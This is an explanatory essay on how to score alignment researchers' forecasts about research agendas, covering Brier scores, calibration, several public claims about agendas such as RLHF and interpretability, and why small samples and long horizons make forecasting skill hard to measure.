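# Small samples and long horizons in measuring how well alignment researchers forecast

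## How forecasts are scored, and what a forecast about an alignment agenda is

AI alignment is the effort to make advanced AI systems reliably act as people intend, without harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, defines it similarly. There is no agreed way to achieve this, so the work has split into agendas, which are sustained lines of research that each have a shared method and goal. Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety lists dozens of them and gives most a short "theory of change", which explains why success would make AI safer.

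One alignment agenda is interpretability, in which researchers try to describe what each component of a trained network computes, so that they can predict how the model will behave in new situations. Another is to write a constitution for a model, a document of values and rules in ordinary language, and train the model to follow it. A third is learning theory, which UK AISI's *Learning Theory* page describes as understanding how the training process shapes a model's behaviour beyond its training examples.

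### Claims about agendas, and who wants them scored

Someone who says that interpretability will let developers catch a deceptive model before release is making an agenda-level claim, a forecast about whether a whole agenda will achieve its goal rather than about what one paper will find. Nobody can score this claim as stated, because two people could watch the same ten years of events and still disagree about whether it came true. A resolvable claim needs a date and a test that both of them would accept. One example is that by the end of 2035, an outside body will have given an interpretability team twenty models, half of which conceal a goal, and the team will have sorted at least eighteen correctly. The horizon, the time between making the forecast and learning its outcome, is then about nine years. The drawback of this precision is that a team could pass the test while the agenda failed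 in its larger aim.

The most obvious reason to care who forecasts such things well is the money at stake. In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a month-old nonprofit that pursues several agendas. The funder's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of the total, $108 million is firm and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution's launch post had described its agendas as bets, "all of which could fail".

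The UK's AI Security Institute spreads its money more thinly. Its Alignment Project has about £27 million and made its first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries, in February 2026. Business Today reported in *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) that most projects will get between £50,000 and £1 million. Either way, funders have to judge which agendas deserve support, and the sums may grow. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Resolution expected more money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from the stock-market flotation of the AI company Anthropic, which has since gone ahead.

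Newcomers face the same choice with their own time. Arb Research compiled its review partly to help new researchers see their options and the existing criticisms of each. Few newcomers or funders can weigh the technical arguments for a dozen agendas themselves, so they defer to someone else, and would prefer someone with a good record. Resolution's founders describe a "meta-research taste", the skill of recognising and promoting people who have good research taste. A record of scored forecasts would give outsiders one way to check such taste.

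### The Brier score

The usual score comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", and so into stating something other than what they thought would happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a remedy for forecasts that come as probabilities. Write 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, take the gap between the stated probability and that number, square it, and average over all the forecasts:

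Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

where N is the number of forecasts, p the stated probability and y the outcome. Lower is better.

Suppose a researcher gives four claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the outcomes are yes, yes, no and no. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.04, and their average, 0.125, is the Brier score. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the 0.6 forecast, the only one on the wrong side of 50%. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for knowing nothing. Scores range from 0, for being certain and right every time, to 1, for being certain and wrong every time.

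Published Brier scores can differ in scale because some researchers still use Brier's original formula. It adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

Why does hedging not pay? Take a forecaster who believes that an event has probability p but states x. The penalty she should expect is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

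Her forecast doesn't affect the second part, and the first part is zero only when x equals p. If she believes 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.30 for stating 100%. If the rule averaged the gaps without squaring them, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate. A scoring rule is called proper if no other statement has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a higher one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the general theory.

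This guarantee applies to forecasters who want the lowest expected score. A researcher who would rather be famous for one bold forecast has a different incentive, and no scoring rule removes it.

The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is strictly proper like the Brier score but much harsher on misplaced certainty. The choice between them can change how forecasters rank. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four agencies' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency came third on the Brier score, ahead of Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but last on the logarithmic score, where its penalty was infinite because it had given zero probability to at least one outcome that occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect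 forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so more forecasts would not necessarily settle such a disagreement.

### Calibration curves

Two people can earn the same Brier score in different ways, so forecasters also look at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 80% likely, about 80% of them happen.

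A calibration curve groups forecasts into bins by stated probability and plots the share of events that happened in each bin against the bin's average forecast or midpoint. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts into five bins. When the stated chance of rain was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. In the next three bins it rained 10%, 29% and 40% of the time, and when the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained half the time. It rained more often when the forecast was higher, so the forecaster could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but every point lies below the diagonal, which means he overstated the chance of rain in every bin.

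Curves from records of that size are unstable. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted three months of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from 2016 and got drastically different curves with nine, ten and eleven equal bins. With ten bins, the curve had a sharp spike near 25%, an artifact of a bin with few forecasts. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins, assuming only that events do not get rarer as the stated probability rises. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster might stray by chance. The algorithm removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but it cannot make up for missing forecasts. An alignment researcher with six settled claims has about one per bin, and a bin with one claim can only show an observed frequency of 0% or 100%.

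### Calibration without insight

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split a Brier score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas in their modern form. Group together all the forecasts that state the same probability. For each group, let p be that probability, f the share of its events that happened, and w the group's share of all the forecasts. Let b be the base rate, the share of all events that happened. Then

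Brier score = Σ w(f − p)² − Σ w(f − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term measures miscalibration and is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The second measures discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Better discrimination lowers the score, and this term is zero when events happen equally often whatever the forecaster said. The last term is the uncertainty in the events themselves.

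In an invented example that illustrates these terms, twenty agendas each have a five-year target, and six meet it, so the base rate is 30%. Ana gives every agenda a 30% chance of meeting its target. Ben gives a 50% chance to the ten agendas he thinks look stronger, and five of them succeed. He gives the other ten a 10% chance, and one succeeds. Cleo divides the agendas the same way, but she gives the stronger ten a 90% chance and the other ten a 10% chance.

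| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: 30% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben: 50% or 10% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Cleo: 90% or 10% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, because her calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal. But a funder learns nothing from her forecasts about which agenda to back. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, likewise notes that the base rate is always a calibrated weather forecast, though few people would call it informative.

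Cleo is a better adviser than Ana, even though she scores worse than Ana and no better than someone who says 50% to everything. Once a funder learns that the events Cleo puts at 90% happen 50% of the time, he can correct her forecasts to match Ben's. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve discrimination. Discrimination is therefore the quality to look for when choosing between agendas, though the funder needs a fair number of Cleo's settled forecasts to know what correction to make.

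The uncertainty term doesn't depend on the forecaster's skill, and it can mislead anyone who compares people across different questions. Suppose one speculative agenda in twenty succeeds. A pessimist who says 5% for each will score 0.0475, which is far better than Ben's score, even though the pessimist has no more insight than Ana. If two researchers forecast different agendas, their Brier scores partly measure which agendas they picked.

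Murphy's split suits a series of similar events, such as rain or no rain, as Merkle and Hartman (2018) explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. When the claims are of mixed kinds, which answer counts as "yes" is often arbitrary, and that choice changes the split. Suppose ten of Ana's twenty claims, three of which came true, are reworded to say that the agenda will miss its target. Ana now gives each of those ten a 70% probability, and seven come true. Her Brier score is still 0.21, but the base rate rises to 50%, the uncertainty term to 0.25, and her discrimination from 0 to 0.04, the same as Ben's, although she knows no more than before. Merkle and Hartman address this by averaging over the possible ways of coding the questions. For a small and varied set of claims about alignment, the plain Brier score on questions that everyone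 answered is safer.

### Few claims and late outcomes

These methods developed in fields where people made many forecasts and learned the outcomes quickly. Brier's colleagues at the Weather Bureau forecast rain over six-hour periods. Bröcker calls calibration a sensible requirement when there is a large archive of forecasts and outcomes. Merkle and Hartman studied a geopolitical tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, in which competitors were given hundreds of questions over four years.

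Forecasts about alignment agendas are different in two ways. First, each person has made few resolvable claims. A researcher may have written a great deal about which agendas are promising but made only a handful of statements with a date and a test attached. With so few claims, luck can easily put the worse forecaster ahead, so it takes far more claims to show which of two people forecasts better.

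The second obstacle is the long horizon. It may take ten years or more to learn whether an agenda achieves its goal, so a researcher who began recording forecasts today would have no track record on the most important questions until the late 2030s. Funders cannot wait that long; Coefficient Giving made its largest grant of this kind in six weeks. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and if they are right, ten-year forecasts will resolve too late to guide the decisions they were meant to inform. The claims that do resolve in time are mostly about single papers and experiments, and someone who is good at predicting those may or may not be good at predicting whether an agenda will succeed.

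## Public claims about whole agendas

Well-known researchers and companies make public claims about whole alignment agendas. Four claims from 2023 and 2025 show how much is missing when someone tries to score one. A judge would need a date and a test to resolve the claim and a probability to score, and people on both sides would have to accept the judge.

### What Christiano expected of human feedback

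Much of chatbots' helpfulness comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano began working on the method at OpenAI in 2017 and defended that work in an essay, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). Later that year, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, he wrote that by 2017 he had expected RLHF to work pretty well with language models. He added that this expectation had shaped his research priorities and his discussions inside OpenAI but had not come through clearly in his public writing.

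The claim has no probability, date, test or judge, but what Christiano did at the time gives it some support. He recalls planning to have RLHF running on language models by the first half of 2018, a timetable that proved about 2.5 times too optimistic. That plan suggests he didn't think the method was hopeless. But a researcher might reasonably spend two years on an idea that he gives a 20% chance if the payoff is large enough, so the effort is weak evidence of the probability he had in mind.

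RLHF was used in ChatGPT, and by that everyday standard it worked, but the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* contain a long argument about how much it contributed. One critic held that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano, who pioneered the method, gave it less credit. He thought ordinary training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. The critic replied by citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved badly in public and which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Both men had watched the same products, and they still could not agree on how well the method had done.

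"Work pretty well" also leaves open how capable a model the method has to work on. RLHF relies on people understanding what a model is doing, and Christiano has long expected simple versions to run into trouble when that becomes hard. Someone who meant that RLHF would make chatbots useful has been right for years, but a prediction that it would keep much stronger systems safe can't be judged yet.

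Christiano also listed misses. He had expected two methods to start working with fairly small language models: AI debate, in which models argue in front of a judge, and splitting hard tasks into easier ones. He was off by about two orders of magnitude in model size. He had also expected reinforcement learning on long tasks to matter more than it had by 2023, and said plainly that he was wrong. A reader later asked whether reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, had made him less wrong than he thought. A forecast with no date can still come true after the forecaster has counted it as a miss.

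### Two deadlines in 2027

Company targets look easier to score because they come with dates. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its goal was to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to work out how to align stronger systems.

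Of the four claims, this one comes closest to being resolvable. It has a deadline of July 2027, and a footnote provides a test and a judge, since solving the problem includes giving evidence that convinces "the machine learning and safety community". But OpenAI gave no probability. It called the goal incredibly ambitious, said success was not guaranteed and said it was optimistic. A forecaster could say all of this whether they put the chance of success at 30% or 80%.

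It is also unclear who would judge success, because OpenAI did not say which members of the community had to be convinced, or how many. Leike raised this concern in an interview three weeks after the announcement, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He described a future system that seems probably aligned, though a few experts remain worried and commercial pressure to release it grows. One reader could then say that the community had been convinced and another that it had not. Leike wanted independent assessment because a team can easily talk itself into believing what it has an incentive to believe.

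He also gave Filan intermediate targets. After two years the team should know which techniques could align the automated researcher, and after three it should have mostly finished building it. If AI progress slowed and no model was good enough for the job, the project might take longer, "but for the best reasons". The forecast is therefore conditional on AI progress, and a judge would have to decide whether the condition held before scoring it. Leike said that if the team simply missed its goal, it would have to tell the public.

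The team lasted less than eleven months of its planned 48, so it did not reach even the two-year target. In May 2024 both leaders left, and Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research. A later Fortune (2024) article reported that about 25 staff remained and that OpenAI had never fulfilled its computing pledge. In its 2025 review, Arb Research found no named successor to the team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI.

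In December 2026, the deadline is seven months away. A strict judge might already call the claim a failure. Another might void it because the team lost its leaders and staff before anyone could learn whether the approach worked. A third might wait until the July deadline, since OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute and the goal did not strictly depend on this one. A forecaster who had put 20% on success would get a Brier score of 0.04 from the strict judge and, for now, no score from the other two.

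Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a narrower target in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei). Gülen (2025) reported in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* that Anthropic aims to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. Even the date is ambiguous, since less than four weeks remain if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and almost thirteen months remain if it means before the year ends.

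"Reliably" and "most" are harder to judge. Suppose an outside body plants one fault in each of 20 models and mixes them with 20 clean ones, and Anthropic's tools find 12 of the faults and raise false alarms on 3 of the clean models. Twelve out of 20 is "most", but people could still disagree about whether tools that missed eight faults are reliable. The result would also cover only the kinds of fault that people know how to plant. Nobody can calculate what share of all problems a tool detects, because the number it misses is unknown.

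Even a specialist can misread a target like this. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, answered Amodei in a post, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He wrote it to refute the idea that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, but edited it after a closer reading convinced him that Amodei had not explicitly claimed anything that strong. If Nanda had bet against Amodei on the day he published, the two might later have found that they had bet on different claims.

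Amodei's target is still open, without a probability or a named outside judge.

### Nanda's change of mind

Nanda had once held the view he criticised. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had once hoped researchers could fully reverse-engineer AI models. He now thought this most ambitious vision was probably dead, and that interpretability would be one useful safeguard among several. He described his change of view as going from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

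One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a model's internal activity into individual concepts. They had been the field's biggest bet, but simpler methods sometimes did better. This is useful to a newcomer choosing an agenda, and it comes from someone who knows the work closely and whose career gives him reason to stay optimistic.

Nanda's claim about interpretability is very hard to score as a forecast. "Low" might mean 5% or 25%, and "high" might mean 60% or 90%. The claim gives no date, and its categories overlap. In the same interview, Nanda said that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful", but it is unclear whether that outcome would make interpretability a medium big deal or an incredibly big one. The claim might also have come true before he made it, since Wiblin already credited the field with some major successes.

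The two halves of Nanda's summary also do not contradict each other. Someone could consistently give interpretability a 10% chance of transforming AI safety and an 80% chance of being at least moderately useful. His change of mind does not necessarily mean that he got the old forecast wrong. If "low chance" meant 10% and the ambitious vision fails, the Brier penalty is only 0.01, which is excellent. He mostly changed his view of where the value lies, which a scoring rule does not measure.

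### How many claims are left to score

| Claim | Probability | Date | Test | Agreed judge | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: RLHF will work pretty well on language models | None | None | None | None | True for chatbots, disputed beyond them |
| OpenAI: solve the core of superintelligence alignment | None | July 2027 | Convincing evidence | A community with no fixed membership | Open, but the team is gone |
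| Amodei: reliably detect most model problems | None | "By 2027" | Vague | None | Open |
| Nanda: high chance of a medium big deal | "High" | None | None | None | Open indefinitely, or already true |

On a strict count, none of the forecasters makes a scorable claim about an agenda in these statements. A generous judge could count one claim for OpenAI and one for Amodei by filling in the missing parts, but the score would then depend heavily on what she filled in. If she reads OpenAI's optimism as a 60% probability and the goal fails, the penalty is 0.36, but if she reads it as 90%, the penalty is 0.81. She would also be comparing two forecasters on one claim each, about different events.

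Christiano did once give forecasts with probabilities and a date. In autumn 2018, he gave a 7.5% chance that transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive by 2028 through reinforcement learning on short tasks. He gave another 7.5% to a scenario in which models became capable enough by 2028 but engineering difficulties delayed their effects for another five to ten years. Both forecasts are about the arrival of powerful AI, though, not about which alignment agenda will succeed.

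In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner complained that people rarely bet or state numbers about existential risk from AI. He had tried to agree on a bet with another researcher and failed. Christiano had also tried with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists. By Turner's account, they ended up betting on when AI would solve a challenge from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Turner considered barely related to their disagreement. There are exceptions on a smaller scale, such as Stephen Casper's numerical predictions about a single interpretability paper.

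Another participant replied that he would happily bet, but that his model and Turner's would probably make the same short-term predictions. He expected AI to look fine until it suddenly did not, so evidence that could distinguish the models would come later. If he has described the models correctly, short-term results would not show which is better. For example, if both give an event a 90% chance, seeing it multiplies the odds between them by 0.9/0.9, or 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

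Turner did not accept the premise. He said that his own model made many detailed predictions about today's systems, so his estimate of alignment's difficulty changed from week to week. A theory that spreads its probability over everything that might happen before a catastrophe should become less credible relative to one that confidently predicts what does happen. If one theory had given an observed event 80% and the other 40%, the odds would double in favour of the first. Turner is right in principle, but this comparison requires both sides to write down their probabilities beforehand, and neither he nor the other participant did so in their exchange.

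### Choosing the record afterwards

People who publish few forecasts in advance tend to build their records by looking back, so someone has to choose which opinions to include. If a coin toss decided whether each of a researcher's twenty opinions about alignment was right, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least five were right. By recalling only five correct ones, the researcher could show a perfect record without having any forecasting skill.

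Christiano did much better than this. He listed several errors, warned that his reading of his own history was likely to be very biased, linked to his archive and invited readers to find predictions he had got wrong. Anyone reviewing their forecasts after the fact can do little more. But readers who check the archive also have to choose which passages to judge him on, and a critic will choose different ones. Checking the archive also can't do much to verify his expectation about RLHF, since by his own account he had not stated it clearly in public.

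People can also improve their record by reinterpreting their past claims. Another contributor to the same thread recalled that in 2019 many researchers had written about robots that would break vases while cleaning a room because nobody had told them not to. He suspected that if such a robot turned out to be well behaved, many of those researchers would say that this had never been the hard part. Others replied that they remembered people saying so at the time, and one supplied a quotation. Neither side could settle the dispute, because the original posts described a problem without saying what would count as evidence that it was easier than the researchers thought.

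### Forecasters who run the agenda

All four of these claims came from people who could affect the outcome. Christiano helped to develop RLHF, Leike co-led the team whose success he was predicting, and Amodei runs the company that has to meet his target. Amodei argues in the same essay that nobody can stop the progress of AI but that people can steer it, and he presumably hopes that publishing his target will help to steer it. Nanda's pessimism may have an effect too, since he told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research. If talented people leave the field because of his view, the ambitious vision becomes less likely to succeed.

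When a forecaster can influence whether an agenda succeeds, it is unclear what a good score would measure. Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of success with ordinary funding and a 50% chance if a company doubles the team. A director forecasts 50% because she intends to double it, and an outsider forecasts 30% because he assumes she won't. Both forecasts are correct given their assumptions about the team. If the company doubles the team, her expected Brier score is 0.25 and his is 0.29. If it doesn't, hers is still 0.25 and his is 0.21. Their ranking therefore depends on a budget decision that the director makes.

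They could avoid this by giving a forecast for each of the two funding levels. But only one of those levels can occur, so half of the forecasts would never resolve, and the field already has too few that do.

A target also differs from a forecast. Leike told Filan that the team had picked four years because the goal was ambitious, felt achievable and would still be useful if AI progressed fast. A manager can sensibly set a target that she expects to miss, if aiming for it gets more done. It is unfair to treat such a target as a confident prediction, and just as wrong to credit her with foresight when she hits it, because she may only have worked hard.

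### Agendas that disappear before their date

OpenAI reorganized its alignment work repeatedly within about three years. Leike told Filan that in 2022 the alignment team had a practical part for current models and a "scalable" part for problems that had not yet arisen. The practical work then spread across other teams, and the scalable part became Superalignment in 2023. By late 2024 that name was no longer in use either. Anyone who made a ten-year forecast in 2022 about OpenAI's scalable alignment agenda would now have to argue over which current team, if any, the forecast refers to.

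Gavin Leech of Arb Research wrote in 2023 that the live alignment agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he started. He also complained that researchers had little shared knowledge of which ideas others had abandoned and which they had only renamed. Long-range forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons are easier to track in this respect because they concern countries, whose names mostly stay the same.

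Even a lower rate of turnover would make most long forecasts unusable. If one in five agendas is dropped or changed beyond recognition each year, about a third last five years and only 11% last ten. Only about one in ten claims with a ten-year horizon would then still refer to a recognisable agenda when it came due.

Voiding the claims whose agendas have disappeared biases the results, because people abandon failing agendas more readily than successful ones. Suppose six of twenty agendas will meet their targets. An optimist gives each a 60% chance and a sceptic gives each 30%. If all twenty claims count, the optimist scores 0.30 and the sceptic a much better 0.21. If researchers quietly drop ten of the fourteen failing agendas before their date and the judge voids those claims, six of the remaining ten succeed, which makes the optimist look perfectly calibrated. The optimist's score improves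 to 0.24, and the sceptic's worsens to 0.33.

If every dropped agenda counts as a failure, a sceptic gets credit even when the team broke up for reasons unrelated to his technical objections, such as quarrels, money or a better offer elsewhere. The best that forecasters can do is to agree beforehand how to score a dropped agenda, and to test for a result that any team could achieve, under any name.

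### Why good news settles first

Another bias would remain even if every claim had a probability, a date, a clear test and an honest judge. A claim that "X will happen by 2036" can come true as soon as X happens, but it can't fail until 2036 is over. Anyone who checks a set of such claims before their deadlines can therefore find successes but no failures.

Suppose someone makes ten of these claims at the end of 2026, each about an event with a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2036. If that chance is spread evenly over the ten years, each event has a 5% chance of happening in any given year. By the end of 2029, the expected number of settled claims is 10 × 0.05 × 3 = 1.5, all of them settled as yes. There is a 20% chance that none has settled.

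This makes anyone who gives high probabilities look more accurate than they are. The table compares a well-calibrated forecaster, who gives all ten claims a 50% probability, with an optimist who gives them 80%. The counts are averages, and the scores cover only settled claims.

| End of year | Settled yes | Settled no | Score at 50% | Score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
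| 2033 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2036 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The optimist appears to be a superb forecaster for nearly ten years, then has five failures at once. A funder who checked the records in 2033 would back the wrong person.

Early results can also favour pessimists. The claim "Developers will still be using this method in 2036" can fail in any year but can come true only at the end. For most claims about whether an agenda will achieve its goal, though, early results favour optimists, which is one reason to be careful with the four claims above. RLHF's success in chatbots was visible within a few years, while the limits that Christiano and Leike expect it to reach will show up only with stronger systems.

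Waiting until 2036 would remove the bias but would not help anyone who has to choose an agenda now. It is better to ask for interim probabilities, much as Leike offered targets for two and three years. The calibrated forecaster would give each event a 15% chance of happening by the end of 2029. All ten of these claims settle on that day, with 1.5 resolving yes and 8.5 resolving no on average, so failures and successes are counted at the same time. If an event has not happened by then, she should also lower her long-range forecast for it from 50% to 0.35/0.85, or about 41%.

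If the optimist spreads his 80% evenly, he gives each event a 24% chance by 2029. His expected Brier score on the interim claims is 0.136, against 0.128 for the calibrated forecaster, so the calibrated forecaster is ahead on average. But the expected gap is only 0.008, compared with 0.09 for the full ten years, and with ten claims a single lucky outcome is enough to reverse the ranking.

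## A simulated contest between two forecasters

Even when every claim can be scored, luck affects which forecaster comes out ahead, and a simulation can measure how much. Whoever runs it sets the true probability of each event and so knows from the start which forecaster is better. They can then repeat the contest a thousand times and count how often the better forecaster wins.

### Perfect forecasts against noisy ones

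Nikos Bosse, a researcher at the forecasting platform Metaculus, ran such a simulation around 2023 and described it in the essay *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*. In each of 1,000 replications, he drew 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated the outcomes at random from them. A perfect forecaster always stated the true probability, while four others stated it with random errors of different sizes.

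Bosse added the errors to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rather than to the probability, because five percentage points matter more near certainty. A move from 50% to 55% changes the odds from 1:1 to 11:9, but a move from 94.5% to 99.5% changes them from about 17:1 to 199:1. The errors followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or noise level, of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. At the highest level, a typical error changes a true 80% to about 60% or 92%, but changes a true 98% only to about 95% or 99%. At a noise level of 0.5, the forecasts differed from the true probabilities by 6.5 percentage points on average.

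He then scored everyone with the logarithmic score, where lower is better. The perfect forecaster averaged 0.501 and the noisiest 0.581. To see whether the scores alone were enough to tell them apart, he ran a paired t-test, which checks whether the average gap between two forecasters' scores on the same questions is larger than chance would usually produce.

With 100 questions, the test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time (its statistical power was below 50%). The better forecaster can finish ahead without the test detecting a difference, but with 50 questions the noisiest forecaster still beat the perfect one in about 8% of contests, and a forecaster with half as much noise did so in about 24%.

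Bosse called this simulated contest an ideal world. Both forecasters answered every question, no outcome influenced another, and nobody had to wait for the results. Contests between alignment researchers have none of these advantages.

### The same result by hand

A short calculation shows why the better forecaster so often loses. Take a claim that comes true with probability q. One forecaster says q and the other says q + d, where d is his error. With y as the outcome, his Brier penalty minus hers is

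(q + d − y)² − (q − y)² = d² + 2d(q − y)

On average y equals q, so the last term averages zero and the mean gap is d². The standard deviation of y is √(q(1 − q)), so the gap's standard deviation is 2d√(q(1 − q)). If the true chance is 80% and he says 70%, her average advantage per claim is 0.01 and the standard deviation, which measures luck, is 0.08. The standard deviation is eight times the advantage because it is proportional to his error, d, and the advantage is proportional to d², which is much smaller when d is small.

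*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) derives the same standard deviation, as does *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), which presents a system for testing AI forecasters against prediction markets. In MacKay's example, every event has a true chance of 50%. A forecaster who is always ten percentage points off still has a 16% chance of beating the perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

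Averaging over n independent claims leaves the mean gap at d² and divides the standard deviation by √n. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the mean has to lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives

n = 31.4 × q(1 − q)/d²

The table applies this to claims with a true chance of 80%. It assumes that two of a researcher's claims settle each year, which is generous, since the four well-known statements about agendas discussed above yielded no scorable claims.

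| The other forecaster says | Error d | Claims needed | Years at two a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.05 | 2,010 | 1,005 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 502 | 251 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 126 | 63 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 56 | 28 |

Halving the error quadruples the number of claims needed. Even in the last row, where the worse forecaster knows nothing about the claims and says 50% to all of them, showing that the other is better would take most of a career.

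The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough for short records, but the result for ten claims is easy to calculate exactly. If she gives all ten 80% and he gives all ten 70%, their scores would tie if 75% of the claims came true, so she scores better if at least eight do. When the true chance is 80%, he wins 32% of the contests, because that is how often seven or fewer claims come true.

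Even if all ten claims came true, the test could not confirm that she is the better forecaster. The two would be equally far off if the true chance were 75%, and at that break-even point all ten claims would still come true 5.6% of the time. A two-sided test at the 5% level allows only 2.5% in each direction. Against a rival who says 50%, the break-even point is 65%, and ten out of ten would be significant but nine would not. She has an 11% chance of getting all ten.

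A reader of Bosse's essay used this shortcut to check the simulation. When each event has a 45% chance of happening and the worse forecaster says 55%, that forecaster wins 24% of contests with 51 questions and 8% of contests with 201.

The logarithmic score gives similar results. For a question with true probability q and noise of size s in the log odds, the average gap is about s²q(1 − q)/2 and its standard deviation is about s√(q(1 − q)). When the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, q(1 − q) averages 1/6. With 50 questions, the average gap is 0.72 standard errors at noise level 0.5 and 1.44 at level 1, so the worse forecaster should win 24% and 7.5% of the time, which agrees with Bosse's results. By the same formulas, 80% power would require about 750 questions at level 0.5 and 190 at level 1.

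### Different claims and opposite errors

A single Brier score is even less stable than the gap between two forecasters' scores on the same claims. A forecaster who correctly gives each of ten claims an 80% chance scores 0.04 if all of them come true, plus 0.06 for each one that fails. On average, two fail and she scores 0.16. But she has an 11% chance of seeing no failures and scoring 0.04, and a 12% chance of seeing four or more and scoring at least 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by giving every claim a 50% chance.

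Error bars on a Brier score usually come from dividing the standard deviation of the individual penalties by √n, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) also uses this method. In this example, that gives 0.24/√10, or about 0.08, which is half of the score she expects.

When two people forecast the same claims, much of this luck cancels, because a surprising failure worsens both their scores. If they forecast different claims, telling the 80% forecaster from the 70% forecaster would take about 6,500 claims from each, instead of 502 shared ones, because the luck no longer cancels. This is true even if every claim has the same true chance. Most public claims about alignment agendas differ from one researcher to the next, since researchers tend to write about their own work.

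Real forecasters are never perfect, and the number of claims needed to show which of two is better depends heavily on whether they err in the same direction. If both have errors, d in the formula becomes the sum of the two, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Suppose the true chance is again 80%. If one forecaster says 70% and the other says 60%, the errors add up to −0.3, and it takes only 56 claims to show who is better. If one says 90% and the other 60%, the errors partly cancel, leaving −0.1, and it takes 502 claims, even though one forecaster is still ten points off and the other twenty. For many disputed agendas, the truth probably lies between the optimist's forecast and the pessimist's, so it would take many claims to show which of them is better.

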